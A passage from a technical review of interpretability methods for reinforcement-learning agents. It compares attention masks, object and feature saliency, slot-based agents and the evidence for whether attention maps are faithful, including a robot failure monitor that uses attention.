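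The mean and median do, however, appear to be in the right order in the six-game rows, which cover Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout. Mott and colleagues reported 743.6% in Boxing and 442.8% in Ms. Pac-Man, and the maximum in Pong is about 118%. If Pham and Cangelosi used these published scores, a median of 1796.6% would require at least 2849.6% in each of the other three games. The mean would then be above 1600%, so the other number in the row, 1513.4%, could not be the mean.

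With the 57-game columns exchanged, the results are:

| Agent | Games | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow baseline | 57 | 139.75% | 922.43% |
| Overlapping convolutions with attention | 57 | 145.99% | 955.48% |
| First stage only | 57 | 133.52% | 896.16% |
| Both stages | 57 | 157.21% | 944.36% |
| Mott and colleagues | 6 | 1513.4% | 1796.6% |
| Both stages | 6 | 1549.71% | 1969.82% |

The full extractor has the highest median of the four Rainbow agents, and its mean is slightly below that of the agent with overlapping convolutions and attention. Pham and Cangelosi reasonably call the two comparable. The sharper mask seems to reduce performance little, if at all, and the second stage recovers what the first loses. However, Pham and Cangelosi ran several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge because agents sometimes got stuck doing nothing, and they don't say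 whether the baselines had the same extra attempts.

Pham and Cangelosi also report that their agent outperformed the agent of Mott and colleagues, but this holds only for the six games. On all 57, the earlier agent's median of 407.1% and mean of 1649.0% are well above the extractor's. They say they limited the comparison because the earlier agent has no public code and needs a lot of computing power, though both teams had scores for all 57 games. Neither comparison can show which kind of attention helps an agent learn better, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and Mott and colleagues trained theirs for at least 2 billion frames, 40 times as many. (Pham and Cangelosi give the figure as 200 million.)

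### What a single mask can express

Only content determines the weights in Pham and Cangelosi's mask, although they claim that it shows both "what" and "where" the agent is looking at. Each score depends on a single square of pixels, and the squares fit the frame exactly, so the first stage needs no padding that could reveal position. Two identical squares therefore have the same score wherever they are. The softmax can change their weights from one frame to the next, but both squares always have the same weight within a frame.

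This rules out location queries. In Enduro, a trip-wire has to put more weight on the road just ahead of the player than on an identical patch of road elsewhere. The extractor can single out a place only if something there looks distinctive, such as the angle of the road's edge. Two rival cars that look the same over the last four frames and fill their squares in the same way get equal weight, even if only one of them is about to hit the player.

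The controller can still respond to just one of the cars, because the masked grid keeps its layout and the second stage processes neighboring cells together. But the controller makes that choice after masking, so the mask doesn't show which car it chose. The mask therefore shows "what" and "where" only in the sense that a viewer can recognize the object under the bright spot and see its position, as on an ordinary heatmap. Pham and Cangelosi's improvement is a spot that fits the object more accurately.

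Dark areas are also harder to interpret than in the agent of Mott and colleagues. A small weight shrinks a cell's features but keeps them separate from those of other cells, so the next layer can enlarge them again. If the mask were uniform, for example, each cell would have a weight of 1/196, and the second stage would receive the whole grid with every value divided by 196. The masks of Yang and colleagues and of Nikulin and colleagues have the same weakness when the grid keeps its layout.

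Pham and Cangelosi judged their mask's clarity by looking at pictures. They acknowledge that there is no standard test of interpretability and describe their claim as intuitive. For Pong and Enduro, they show five consecutive frames in which their mask is sharper than one from overlapping convolutions. They did not measure how often the mask covers an object, or ask viewers to compare the masks without knowing which agent produced each one.

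They also report clear masks in all 57 games, whatever the agent's game score. They count this in the method's favor, but it suggests that a sensible-looking mask doesn't show that the agent is playing sensibly. They also ran an agent trained on Krull in the game Hero, and one trained on Hero in Krull, and found that the masks partly carried over. This is consistent with scoring squares by their content, since squares that look alike in the two games would get similar scores.

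Pham and Cangelosi's argument for a single map deserves more weight. They argue that it is more consistent, easier to understand and less computationally demanding. A viewer of Mott and colleagues' agent has to interpret four maps, whose roles change from game to game. For example, the player's character appears in the third head in Space Invaders but in the first in River Raid. Some of this inconsistency is expected, however, because Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and nothing assigns a fixed role to each head.

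Whether one map is better than several depends on what the controller receives. In a mask-based agent, the controller receives one weighted grid, so one mask records all of the weighting. The two gazes of Yang and colleagues show a separation that the controller can't use. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, each head gives the controller a separate answer, so merging the four maps would hide differences that can affect the action, such as one head tracking cars while another attends to the road.

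### A learned gaze window

In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) restrict the mask to an oval window. A small module takes the grid of image features and predicts five numbers that set the window's center, widths and tilt. The agent then multiplies its features by weights that fall off smoothly from the center. An extra training signal, based on comparing moments that look similar but lead to different rewards, moves the window towards whatever distinguishes them. On simulated robot tasks, the method reached a 50% success rate up to 2.52 times as efficiently as the baseline. The module could make the window follow an object or keep it in one place whatever the image shows, so both content and location can affect where the agent looks, and a picture of the window doesn't separate their effects. The designers also partly determine the window's size, because training penalizes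 widths that deviate from a preset target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single window is a poor fit for tasks that require attention to several places at once, such as those with two robot arms.

The designs compare as follows:

| Agent | What can decide where it looks | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | Content and location, as separate terms | Four weighted averages of features and position channels, plus the queries |
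| Yang and colleagues | Content, plus any leaked position | The whole grid, reweighted |
| Nikulin and colleagues, coarse version | Content, plus any leaked position | The whole grid, reweighted |
| Nikulin and colleagues, sharp version | Content, plus any leaked position | One weighted sum, without the layout |
| Tang and colleagues | Content | The coordinates of ten patches |
| Pham and Cangelosi | Content | The whole grid, reweighted |
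| Lee and colleagues | Content and location, not separated | The whole grid, reweighted |

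## Naming the object or feature attended to

A red area in a what-where map shows that content drew a head's attention there, but not which content. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the content score adds up eight image-dependent key channels, none of which has a name. If the red area lies over a rival car in Enduro, the head could be responding to the car's color, to anything that moves against the road, or to a small pattern of pixels that people have no word for, though a viewer will probably conclude that the head attends to cars.

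A researcher can name what the agent attends to by listing the objects in the game and measuring how much each one matters, or by finding the features inside the network that respond at the bright spot and checking what else they respond to. A designer can also build an agent that divides the image into objects before it chooses an action.

### Removing an object from the frame

The most direct way to find out whether an object matters is to remove it. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. Each type of object in an Atari game is a sprite, a small picture that looks nearly the same every time the game draws it. Their program slides a stored picture of each sprite across the frame and marks the places that match, a technique called template matching. It then paints over one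 object in the background color, runs the network on the altered frame and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in frame $s$, and $s_o$ is the same frame without the object. An object counts as "good" if $w$ is positive and "bad" if it is negative. For example, if $Q$ is 50 with a ghost in the frame and 58 without it, $w$ is −8, so the ghost is "bad".

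Unlike the saliency score of Greydanus and colleagues, this score keeps the sign of the change. It also needs only one extra run of the network per object. But it measures the effect on the estimate for one action rather than on the choice between actions. If removing the ghost raised the estimates for all directions by 8, the ghost would still score −8, even though the agent would move as before.

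Iyer and colleagues tested the object saliency maps on 40 people. In one task, each person watched a five-second clip of the agent playing and judged whether three maps came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second task, half of them saw three screenshots, half saw the maps for the same frames, and everyone predicted the agent's next move. The groups did about equally well, with 58.0% correct for the maps and 56.5% for the screenshots.

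The results varied widely between the ten clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that it would go down. In another clip, the people with screenshots did better. The maps showed each object as a shaded shape without a label, so the people with maps had each object's score but often could not name the object.

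The method needs a picture of every sprite in advance, and an object without one gets no score, however much the agent relies on it. Template matching also suits Atari games better than camera images, where an object's size and angle keep changing.

### Adding up saliency over each object

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) leaves the frame intact and sums a saliency map over each object. It calls the result a hierarchical attention profile, although it computes the profile from saliency, not attention weights.

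The paper's main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back one layer at a time as relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

To build a profile, Beylier and colleagues collect 50 frames in which every object on their list is visible and no two overlap, and label the pixels of each object. For each frame $x$, they compute the relevance $R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)$ of every neuron $k$ in the last hidden layer, and keep the smallest set $S$ of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of the total. They then trace each of these neurons back to the pixels. The profile's entry for object $o_j$ is

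$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x), \qquad R_j^{(k)}(x) = \sum_{p \in P_{o_j}} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $P_{o_j}$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$.

Suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3 in one frame of Breakout. The first draws 0.5 of its relevance from the ball and 0.1 from the bricks, and the second draws 0.2 from the ball and 0.7 from the bricks. The ball's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the bricks' score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.27.

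A large object can score high in such a sum just because it covers more pixels. Beylier and colleagues therefore compare the same objects, in the same frames, between agents or between stages of training. They also pair the profiles with tests of behavior, partly to answer a critique by Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers rarely test their interpretations of saliency maps.

The Breakout agents were trained with four algorithms. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while DQN and QR-DQN estimate the value of each action and learn from a stored sample of past play. Early in training, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their game scores improved noticeably. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks, which eventually made up about 60% of their profile, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

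The experimenters then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of them. So the profile identified an object whose appearance some of the agents depended on. But the four algorithms belong to only two families, which differ in more than their attention to bricks, so the comparison can't show that attention alone predicts how fragile an agent will be.

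For a second study, Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of Pong. One has a single ball, one adds a second ball that never earns a reward, and one rewards the agent for hitting the second ball with its paddle. Agents attended mostly to the first ball when the second was unrewarded, and mostly to the second when hitting it earned a reward. Each agent was also given 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of their attention profile. Those trained with the unrewarded ball still attended to it somewhat, and sometimes went for it.

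Swapping the colors of the two balls did not change these preferences. Beylier and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned which ball was relevant and weren't responding to simple visual cues. But an agent that can still pick out the first ball after the swap must recognize it by some property, perhaps its movement or starting point. The label "ball 1" identifies the object the agent relies on but doesn't specify that property.

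The third study extends the idea beyond images. A simulated arm with 26 muscles has to press whichever of four colored buttons matches a display, using vision and proprioception (information about its own joints and forces). The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that, because the buttons never moved, the agents had learned where to reach without looking. New agents, trained with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, attended significantly more to the buttons, though they scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents. This result fits their explanation, but moving the buttons for the original agents and checking whether they missed would have tested it more directly.

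The main findings also held with other saliency methods, including gradients and blurring. The drawback is that the list of objects is made by hand. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of objects can bias the profile, and that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label. If an agent steered by the gap between two cars, the method would assign the gap's relevance to the cars.

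### Shares of attention in robot policies

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, use a similar sum to catch robots in the act of failing. They studied four vision-language-action policies, networks that take a camera image and an instruction in words and output a robot's movements. The policies have attention built in. Darwish and colleagues weight it by its influence on the predicted action and scale it to sum to one over the image patches. If $a_p$ is the weight on patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of the patch that object $o$ covers, the object's share of attention is

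$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}$$

If a bowl covers 80% of a patch with attention weight 0.5 and 50% of another with weight 0.3, its share of the attention is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

They then group the shares by the objects' roles in the instruction. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate form one group, the unnamed object with the largest share (perhaps the stove) forms a second, the remaining objects form a third, and the gripper forms a fourth. The groups mean the same thing in every task, so a monitoring program can compare a new run with a successful earlier one, allowing for differences in speed. The program stops the robot if the pattern of attention stays too far from the successful one for three seconds.

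Darwish and colleagues tested the monitor on 130 reworded instructions in a simulated kitchen, with a limit of 20 seconds per run:

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped | 58 of 67 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 3 of 63 | 5 of 115 | 3 of 105 | 5 of 119 |
| Median time of stop | 10.3 s | 9.6 s | 11.5 s | 5.0 s |
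| Failed runs stopped, using only the share of the named objects | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| Failed runs stopped, using the robot's movements instead of attention | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the monitor works much better when it also follows the other groups and the order in which attention moves between them than when it follows only how much attention the right objects get. For two of the four policies, the same kind of comparison applied to the robot's movements did at least as well as the one applied to attention. In most of the failures that the monitor didn't detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

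In another test, Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions, made by recombining actions and objects. It followed none of them, and in 43 cases it carried out or attempted a task from its training instead. In the 23 runs where the robot engaged with the most relevant named object, that object's median share of attention early in the run was 0.26, versus 0.06 in the other runs.

The figures in the table rely on perfect outlines of every object, which the simulator provides. When Darwish and colleagues replaced most of these with outlines from segmentation software, detection fell to 82% for OpenVLA and 92% for UniVLA and stayed the same for the other two. Part of the loss occurred because the software merged three drawers and their cabinet into one object. The software also tended to extend the gripper's outline into the arm, so they kept the simulator's outline for the gripper.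 When they used the software's outline for the gripper too, detection was 76% for OpenVLA and 84% for UniVLA, but it rose to 93% for OpenVLA-OFT. The monitor has not yet been run on a physical robot.

### Features inside the network

An object list reflects how a person divides up the scene, and the network may divide it differently. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) started from the network instead. Its agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs to the right, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's probability of finishing the level.

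They first divide the value estimate among the activations of one hidden layer. If $A(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on frame $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the value estimate, the attribution is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The method, called integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero to their actual size, averages the value estimate's sensitivity to each activation along the way, and multiplies each average by that activation. This gives one number for each channel at each position, so each number relates to both a feature and a place. The numbers add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, the value estimate minus what it would be with all the activations at zero.

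The layer has 32 channels, too many to inspect at once. Hilton and colleagues reduce them to a few features with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. Each position in each sampled frame is a separate row of the table, so the patterns can't depend on the layout of the image. To name a feature, a person looks at the patches of game frames where it responds most strongly and writes a label, such as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle". The positions of the feature's attributions show where it matters in the current frame, and their signs show whether it raises or lowers the value estimate.

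Hilton and colleagues checked the names by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the player collided with in the levels it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
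| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made the agent collide with buzzsaws far more often and left its other abilities intact, which is strong evidence that the label is right. But removing the feature increased failures only about 40% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did (last row), so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways.

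Some features have no good name. Hilton and colleagues' labels include "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?". Their "coin" feature also responds strongly to something other than coins. The game displays the player's speed as two gray squares in the top left corner, and the feature responds when one of them is white, which means that the player is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so later layers can use the same feature for both purposes and distinguish them by position. The name "coin" is therefore correct only in part of the frame, and interpreting a feature may require knowing where it is active.

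Agents trained on more varied levels seem to have a larger share of features that can be clearly named. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game that generates its levels at random. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. These judgments are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call their explanation, that varied training produces interpretable features, "highly unproven". If this is right, features may be hard to name in agents trained on Atari games, whose levels vary much less.

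### Following one feature back to the image

Concept relevance propagation gives each feature its own heatmap. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), and they too say they aim to answer both "where" and "what". Their "where" is the part of the image where a feature matters, so it doesn't correspond to the location score of Mott and colleagues.

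The method modifies layer-wise relevance propagation. In the ordinary version, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes a share to each neuron $i$ that feeds it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to $j$ and $z_j$ is the total of all such contributions. If $R_j$ is 10 and neuron $i$ supplied 3 out of 5, it receives 6. The new version adds a filter:

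$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\sum_{c \in \theta}\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of chosen channels, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. Relevance that arrives at any channel in that layer outside $\theta$ stops there. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a map of where the evidence for the chosen channel lies, and the sum of the map measures how much the channel contributed to the output.

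Achtibat and colleagues name a channel by collecting the images in which it had the most relevance to an output. The usual method is to collect the images that activate the channel most, but they prefer relevance because a channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the output. In one classifier, four channels all responded to buttons and keys, so activation alone would have labeled all four "buttons". But two of them counted as evidence for a remote control and against a laptop, one did the reverse, and the fourth hardly affected either output.

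For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlights the head. The separate maps show channels that respond to a red spot and to black eyes on the head, two that respond to dots on the body, and one that responds to stripes and elongated dots on the wings. The red channel also responds to a red streak in the tail.

One channel can need several names. Achtibat and colleagues found that a classifier used one channel to recognize watermark text. This helped it identify safes, whistles and can openers, because many photographs of these objects have watermarks. For other classes, the same channel picked up a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

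A user study also tested whether the extra detail helps people. Participants had to judge from an explanation whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. With concept relevance propagation, they recognized 89.1% of the cases in which it had and 72.6% of those in which it hadn't, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% with the next best method, an ordinary heatmap. Yet they rated the explanations from concept relevance propagation as the least clear of the five kinds tested. They also knew in advance which artifact to look for, an advantage that someone investigating an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have.

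Beylier and colleagues also trace neurons one at a time to compute their profile, but they then add the results together. Keeping these results separate would give a table with a row for each object and a column for each neuron.

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes single neurons in an agent by combining simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not". A search program scores how well each combination matches the neuron's activity, keeps the best ones and extends them. The paper tests this on a card game and a lunar landing task, where the agent receives numbers rather than images, so the method names features without locating them in an image.

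Two papers apply sparse autoencoders to robot policies. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this separately for each image patch and measures how active each feature is in each region of the scene. Some features were selectively associated with failures in which the policy hallucinated the state of the scene, but this association doesn't show that the policy uses those features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses steering to test whether the policy uses a feature, holding the feature at a high value while the policy runs.

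### One bright region, scored both ways

The same spot can get different labels from object scores and feature scores. In one CoinRun frame, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step. Hilton and colleagues found that the buzzsaw feature had responded to the player's character, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw in the same frame had less effect.

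Suppose that the attributions in such a frame, in percentage points, are as follows (the numbers are invented, and the second feature is one that Hilton and colleagues labeled "agent or enemy moving right"):

| | Buzzsaw feature | "Agent or enemy moving right" | Total for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's character | −8 | +1 | −7 |
| Real buzzsaw | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total for the feature | −11 | +1 | −10 |

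A profile by object, given in the right-hand column, correctly shows that the player's character lowers the value estimate most, but a reader might infer that the character is in a dangerous position. A profile by feature, given in the bottom row, correctly shows that the network's response to buzzsaws is responsible, but a reader might infer that the real buzzsaw caused the drop. Only the −8 in the top left cell reveals the mistake, because it shows that the buzzsaw feature is responding to the player's character.

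The two readings also predict different effects from changing the color of the player's character, which comes in beige, blue and green as well as gray-blue. A beige character in the same place would lower the value estimate just as much if position were the problem, but the drop would probably shrink or disappear if the false match were the problem.

Real frames are more complicated than the table. Hilton and colleagues report that most features in this frame had large positive and negative attributions at the same time, and that much of the attribution lay outside all the named features.

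The same two steps would work on a red area in the what-where map of Mott and colleagues. To name the object, a researcher could add up the head's attention over the pixels of each object, as Darwish and colleagues do, though a cell's features can come from up to 14 pixels outside the cell. To name the feature, the researcher could use the content score, which is a sum of eight terms, $q_l K_{i,j,l}$, one for each image-dependent key channel. If one channel contributed 5 of a rival car's content score of 6, the researcher could collect the frames and cells where that channel is highest and see what they have in common. The researcher should first subtract the channel's average over the grid, as with the map's colors. A single channel might not have a clear name.

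### Agents that divide the image into objects

In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) avoid the need for a list or a search by building object representations into the agent. Their agent, STICA, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains on the model's predictions.

An encoder compresses each frame into five vectors called slots. A decoder turns each slot into a separate picture and a mask that shows which pixels the slot represents. A sixth vector, the same in every frame, represents the fixed background. The masks sum to one at each pixel, and the decoder uses them as weights to blend the pictures into a copy of the frame. Training rewards accurate copies and predictable slots, without using object labels. In practice, each slot tends to represent one object.

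Two separate transformers then compute the policy and the value estimate from the slots. A small network gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is, and the transformers multiply the slot's attention weight by this score before rescaling the weights to sum to one. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causal attention, but they make clear that "causal" refers only to dependence between the network's parts. To draw an attention map, they spread each slot's average weight $A^k$ over its mask $M^k$:

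$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} M^k A^k$$

Darwish and colleagues add up the attention to patches within each object's outline, whereas STICA attends to whole objects and uses their outlines only to display the result. In that display, a pixel that belongs 90% to a slot with weight 0.6 and 10% to a slot with weight 0.2 has a brightness of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on navigation tasks in which the agent has to reach a green target or press a green button among obstacles. In the published maps, the value network attends almost exclusively to the target. The policy network attends mostly to the target but also to other objects, understandably, since steering requires avoiding obstacles. Without causal attention, both maps spread over many objects, and without the separate background vector, they spread over the background too. Averaged over eight tasks, STICA scored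 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, the best of the other agents, although DreamerV3 was clearly better on the simplest task. The maps show only a few examples, and Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test them by removing objects.

Slots have no names either. A viewer has to look at each slot's picture to see what it holds, and the contents can change. In one sequence, after a purple cube left the view, a blue circle appeared in a different slot from before. This doesn't affect the agent, which ignores the order of the slots, but a record of attention to "slot 4" would mix up different objects. When there are fewer than five objects, the spare slots fill with meaningless parts of the scene, such as the horizon. When there are more than five, some objects would have to share a slot or go missing. The separation of objects from background can also be imperfect. In the version without the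 background vector, faint background appeared in the objects' slots and shadows of objects appeared in the background.

Slots also combine an object's position with its appearance, which the design of Mott and colleagues keeps separate. The decoder has to redraw each object in its correct place from the slot alone, so the slot must contain both. When the policy network attends to the slot with the green button, the map identifies the object more clearly than a what-where map could. But the map has no separate scores for appearance and position, so the weight could be high because the slot holds a green button or because it holds something straight ahead.

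## Whether the maps show what drives the agent's actions

An attention map can cover an object exactly while the agent's action depends on something else. A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect the network's output. Mott and colleagues argue that their agent's maps are more trustworthy than ordinary heatmaps because they show the weights the network uses to process the frame before the agent acts.

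### The argument from the bottleneck

Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. All the visual information behind an action passes through the attention sum.
2. Regions with low weights contribute almost nothing to the sum.
3. So the bright regions show what the agent used.

The agent's structure guarantees the first premise for the current frame. But the LSTM that chooses the action also receives the previous action and reward, and has its own memory. Atari games are predictable, with enemies that appear at regular times, so an agent could learn a sequence of moves and play it from memory while attending to the ball. The map would then be bright in a place that did not affect the action. The premise also applies to grid cells, not pixels, because a cell's features can come from a wide area around it and from earlier frames.

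The second premise ignores the values that the weights multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which analyzes Transformers, points out that a position's contribution depends on both its weight and the size of the vector read there. It proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha$ alone. The problem is limited for Mott and colleagues' agent because every output of a standard convolutional LSTM lies between −1 and 1. A cell with a weight of 0.01 therefore can't add more than 0.01 to any channel of the answer, though many such cells together can still contribute more than one cell with a high weight.

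Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the cell containing the player's character and 0.01 on each of 20 other cells, and one value channel responds to ghosts. If that channel is at 0.05 in the character's cell and close to 1 in the others, the character's cell adds 0.04 to the answer and the other 20 together add about 0.20. Most of the head's output about ghosts would then come from cells that look dark on the map.

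Even if both premises hold, they imply only that the agent did not use the dark regions at that step. It may not have used the bright ones either, because the softmax forces every head to put its weight somewhere, and the layers after the sum may not use its answer. An attention map is therefore better evidence of what the agent left out than of what it acted on. Mott and colleagues write that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", and they ran several checks.

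### The checks of 2019

Mott and colleagues pasted an enemy fish into the frames of Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, to rule out that the agent had merely memorized the game's patterns. The fish came in from the left at the beginning of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the pixels, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

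This is the most direct evidence in the paper. Information about the fish could reach the LSTM only through the attention heads, so something the heads read must have changed the action. A memorized sequence of moves would not have included the second shot. But the paper describes only one example and doesn't say how often the agent reacted this way over repeated trials.

A second experiment bears on the premise about low weights. Mott and colleagues reran trained agents after deleting every weight below a fraction $t$ of the highest weight in the same map, and rescaled the rest to sum to one:

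$$\mathcal{A}_{i,j}(t) = \frac{\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i,j}(t)}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i',j'}(t)}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i,j}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \ge t \max A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They report that performance did not degrade for $t$ up to 0.1. These are the scores at 0.1 as a percentage of the scores with the full map, from 15 runs of each:

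| Game | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The cutoff could in principle remove 98% of a head's attention, if the highest weight in a map were 0.018 and each of the other 539 cells had just under a tenth of that. Mott and colleagues don't report how much it actually removed. The margins of error are also wide. If they are standard errors, the figures for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man are compatible with both no loss and the loss of a third of the score. The average across the four games, weighted toward the more precise results, is about 93% ± 7%. So the agents did not depend heavily on the faint parts of their maps, though removing those parts may have lowered scores slightly.

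The experiment tests whether the brighter regions are enough for the agent to play well, not whether the agent needs each of them. A head would pass even if the later layers didn't use its answer. The cutoff also barely changes a widely spread map, and some heads have such maps in each of the two frames for which Mott and colleagues plot the weights.

The paper's remaining check compares the attention maps with blur-based saliency in Ms. Pac-Man, where the policy saliency matched one head and the value saliency another. The agent played more than 200 normal frames and then received the last frame repeatedly, each time with the blur in a different place. Some of the agreement follows from this design, because blurring a spot that no head reads can't change the output much unless the blur itself attracts attention. The saliency therefore has to fall mostly where the heads are looking. The match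 between different heads and different outputs is more informative, since it suggests that the later layers use both heads' answers, and for different purposes. The paper shows this in an example and doesn't measure the overlap.

None of these checks tests whether the labels "what" and "where" are correct. An attention head could have responded to the fish because it looked like an enemy, or because it crossed a place the head was already attending to, and Mott and colleagues published no what-where map of that sequence. The cutoff treats a weight the same way whether content or location produced it. Blurring a spot that matters changes the output in either case.

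### Claims that rest on heatmaps

Researchers seldom go as far as Mott and colleagues did. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019, published at ICLR 2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents' behavior from the 11 that used saliency maps as evidence. They count attention maps as a kind of saliency map.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims with a further experiment | Claims that explain the behavior |
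|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Object | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Jacobian (derivative-based) | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| All types | 46 | 3 | 40 |

Testing a claim about an agent can take little work. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent left it uneaten. The same researchers turned the triangular formations in Space Invaders upside down, and their agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Visualizations of a Seaquest agent suggested that it had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Its developers watched it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

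Some of the untested claims would be hard to test. Atrey and colleagues cite a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and ask what observation could disprove this.

Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The five include the claims about trip-wires in Space Invaders, path scanning in Ms. Pac-Man, and Enduro heads that search by content or by location. The fish test isn't on the list, although it is the kind of experiment Atrey and colleagues ask for. It bears on the first of the five claims, that the agent attends to things relevant to its task, which is listed under Seaquest as having no experiment. Counting the fish test would raise the number of claims with an experiment from three to four. The claims about trip-wires, path scanning and the Enduro heads would remain untested.

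### Changing the game and not just the picture

Atrey and colleagues then tested hypotheses of their own. Blurring or masking an image produces frames that the game could never draw, and the network's response to such frames may mean little. So they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's state, such as a brick's position, and then draws the frame as usual. Their agents were ordinary convolutional networks without memory or attention.

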